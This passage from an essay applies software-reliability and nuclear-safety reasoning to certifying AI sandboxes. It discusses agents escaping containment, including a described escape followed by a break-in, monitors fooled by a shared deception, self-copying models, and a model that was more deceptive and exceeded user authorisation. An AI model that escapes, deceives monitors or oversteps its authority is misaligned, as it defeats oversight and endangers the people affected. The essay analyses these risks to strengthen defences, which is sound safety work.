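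A credible proof or review therefore helps a great deal, because it lets the assessor start with a high p. Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel uses the same idea. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the worst case for collections of possible prior beliefs.

These calculations assume that each hour is an independent trial. An assessor who doubts this can find that, as failure-free tests accumulate, their conservative confidence that the system meets its target first rises and then falls towards zero. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) demonstrates this with three sets of prior beliefs.

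A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), explains why a very long run of successful tests may not show that a system is reliable. The tests may be so similar that they all succeed together even though the system is not quite good enough. If the assessor's other evidence is too weak to exclude this, more testing does not help. The warehouse vehicle could easily be in that position if it spent a million hours in the same well-lit aisles, and so could a supervisor whose agent had only ever done routine work.

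### Why a new model restarts the count

A boundary's failure-free record applies only to the environment in which it was collected. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software. Most of the stress on a sandbox comes from the agent inside it, so replacing the agent's model is like moving the sandbox to an unknown environment.

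They also noted that fixing a bug can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A new AI model is a far larger change than a bug fix.

Models change often. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after Astra's release. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and replaces the model every month. Each model accumulates at most 730,000 hours, which supports a bound of about four failures per million hours. The company can never claim a lower failure rate from service alone, even if its boundary works for decades.

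Some of the operating record still applies when the model changes. Power cuts and worn memory chips are about as frequent under one model as another, so the hours run with the old model still bound the rate of failures from these causes. The assessor's confidence that the boundary has no gap also carries over, though years of success with a weak agent do little to raise it.

### The nuclear policy on common-cause failure

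Regulators can require designers to assume that a boundary has failed, whatever the cause, and to show that the rest of the system would prevent serious harm. Regulators then do not have to establish how often the boundary will fail. US nuclear policy applies this approach to software faults in reactor protection systems.

A protection system usually has several redundant channels, but if all of them run the same software, one fault may disable them all. Under a policy from 1993, which the NRC later summarised for the industry, the owner has to analyse the effect of such a failure for each event in the plant's accident analysis. In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

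1. Take an event, such as a break in a steam pipe.
2. Assume that a common-cause failure disables the digital protection system just when the plant needs it. Nobody has to identify the fault responsible.
3. Calculate what would happen to the reactor, using realistic values instead of pessimistic ones.
4. If nothing else would keep the plant safe, provide another means that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

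Suppose the analysis shows that the operators have 30 minutes to shut the reactor down. A manual switch that does not depend on the protection software might be enough. If they had only one minute, the plant would probably need a second automatic system, perhaps one built from relays.

An owner who assumes that the whole function has failed also does not need to decide whether hardware or software caused the failure. The NRC's *Embedded Digital System Reliability and Safety Analyses* (2001), a University of Virginia study, found that existing definitions of common-cause failure treated the two separately, although they work so closely together that engineers have to analyse them as a unit.

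The NRC relaxed the policy in 2023. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, had asked the commissioners to accept risk-based arguments, including arguments for having no second automatic system. They agreed, with some edits. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the new rules. The owner may now show that the failure is reasonably prevented, that something would mitigate it, or that it "is not risk significant". If the failure is a significant risk and the owner cannot show that other measures are adequate, the owner must still provide a diverse means. It may be automatic or manual, and it need not be safety equipment if its quality is good enough. The control room must also have independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the owner proposes something equally safe.

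The new flexibility partly reintroduces the sceptic's problem, because an owner who argues that a failure is too improbable to matter has to estimate a probability that the sceptic says nobody can justify. Arguing that the consequences would be mild does not require that estimate.

Even the original policy could miss unforeseen faults. A protection system can fail by doing the wrong thing at the wrong time as well as by doing nothing, and the owner must decide which of these failures to analyse. The judgement that a backup is "unlikely" to share the fault can also be wrong. Still, the approach can work against a failure that nobody predicted. When the A330's computers failed in Taipei, the pilots braked by hand and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

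### Assuming that an agent gets out

The equivalent for the hospital would be to assume that its agent has obtained every password the supervisor holds. Without asking how, the designers would work through the worst things the agent could do and check what would limit the harm.

If it deletes the medication records, the hospital needs a copy that can't be altered with any of those passwords, such as disks that staff disconnect after each backup. The nurses also need printed charts to work from until someone restores the database. Unnoticed changes to the doses would be worse, because the backups would copy them too. The pharmacy could keep its own record on a separate system and compare it with the hospital's every day.

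Sending the records to an outsider is different because no backup can undo it. The hospital could limit the loss with a device outside the supervisor's control that caps how much data can leave the network each hour. Otherwise, it would have to keep most of the records out of the agent's reach.

As in nuclear safety, a backup should be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. A second copy of an agent's model is therefore a poor monitor for the agent, because both may have the same blind spot. A manual switch that disconnects the network is much less likely to share the agent's faults, but it only works if someone is there to use it.

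OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In June 2026, staff had received an alert and let the test continue.

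The rule accepts that containment can fail but relies on the monitors to detect the failure. Some of those monitors are language models. A plant owner would have to explain why the monitors are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the boundary, which would be hard if the agent had found a deception that worked on both.

An hour may also be too long. In the July incident, more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the break-in at Hugging Face, but a faster agent might do its damage in minutes. If a model could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, no later step would reliably recover it. Nothing would then make a failed boundary tolerable, and the developer should not run that model behind that boundary.

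### Certificates with conditions

A certificate can also state what it depends on and lapse when that changes. The US National Academies recommend that developers of critical software make explicit claims about its dependability and give much more prominence to their assumptions about its environment. An assessor can then attach a check to each assumption. A certificate for the hospital's boundary might include these:

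| Assumption | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the model that the assessor tested | The supervisor compares the model's identifier at every start | The new model gets read-only access until the assessor approves it |
| The agent can reach only the listed services, and they can reach only the listed networks | An automatic scan from inside the sandbox every night | The hospital disconnects the agent |
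| Memory errors are rare | The computer counts the errors it corrects | The hospital moves the supervisor to another machine |
| Staff respond to alerts within 30 minutes | A surprise drill every month | The agent works only during office hours |

The certificate might also expire after six months, so that an assessor has to look for new kinds of attack even if every check has passed.

Such checks can catch some unforeseen faults, because these faults may still affect something that is being measured. For example, a new way of flipping bits might raise the count of corrected errors before it defeats the correction. However, engineers cannot attach a check to an assumption that nobody has written down, and some written assumptions are hard to observe. For instance, no sensor can detect that the supervisor's rules fail to describe what the hospital needs.

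Aviation already has conditional approvals of this sort. A twin-engine airliner may fly routes up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport only if its engines are reliable enough, which usually means no more than about 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours across the world fleet. The count includes shutdowns from every cause. If the rate rises, regulators can restrict the routes. This works because the permitted shutdown rate is high enough to measure, and because the aircraft can fly on one engine.

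An approval can also widen in stages. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting less strict requirements for some systems when they first enter service, and openly treating the remaining risk as a social and political decision. The hospital could first let its agent restart test servers, then ordinary servers, and only after a long period without failures, the servers that hold medication records. Each stage would produce evidence for the next while limiting the harm a failure could do. If the model changed, the agent would return to the first stage.

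### OpenAI's safety cases and outside assessors

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the claim includes the context, a safety case is a natural way to set out a conditional certificate.

OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026. According to its *Safety Systems* page, they cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, for containment, the guidelines recommend repeatedly attacking the sandboxes with models taken from the training runs themselves. They also recommend attacking every service that a model could access during training, which would have included the package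 server in July. Under the guidelines, logs should be stored where nobody can rewrite them, and a priority alert should pause the run automatically.

Testing the boundary with the model it has to contain is a good answer to the problem of the restarted count, because the evidence comes from the new model rather than its predecessor. But if the model fails to escape, the test cannot show that it would fail again after more training.

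The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn by trial and error, and not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and again before it could move from staff use to release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

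An outside regulator judges an airliner or a reactor, whereas OpenAI approves its own safety cases, so its approvals are not certificates.

Independent assessors have started work on related questions, but none, as described, has the main task of checking whether the sandboxes can contain the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four organisations access to internal models, code and monitoring systems, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

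*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the limits of the access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

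These assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. OpenAI's formal obligations may not cover the training environment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by the European Union's AI Act and a US law on frontier AI, applies to models released outside the company. It applies to models used internally only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It is doubtful that this wording covers a research test like the one in July.

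### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should try to show how the system could be unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006 supports her view. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for about 30 years was safe anyway. They looked less carefully for faults because of that record, even though it could not rule them out.

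Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers who follow a checklist may also be biased towards believing that their system is safe, and that this bias is harder to see without a written argument, which gives critics something specific to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a method in which the writers must record reasons why each step could be wrong, then either answer them or openly accept them as remaining doubts. Under OpenAI's guidelines, people similarly write dissents before approval, in the form of a "pre-mortem" in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why.

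This helps only if the critics can discover something new and somebody acts on it. In the first of the two articles, thezvi objects that OpenAI's guidelines still list risks one by one, which gives little protection against a risk that nobody lists. The article also proposes counting any escape attempt as an incident, even if the boundary stops it. That would make confirmation bias harder to sustain, because a developer could no longer present a month of blocked escapes as a month without incidents.

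OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that bad test results can lead a company to act against its commercial interest. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had more often gone beyond what users authorised. Staff could measure these problems and compare them with the earlier model's results. A warning that the boundary may have an undiscovered gap gives managers much less evidence, but delaying a training run because of it costs just as much.
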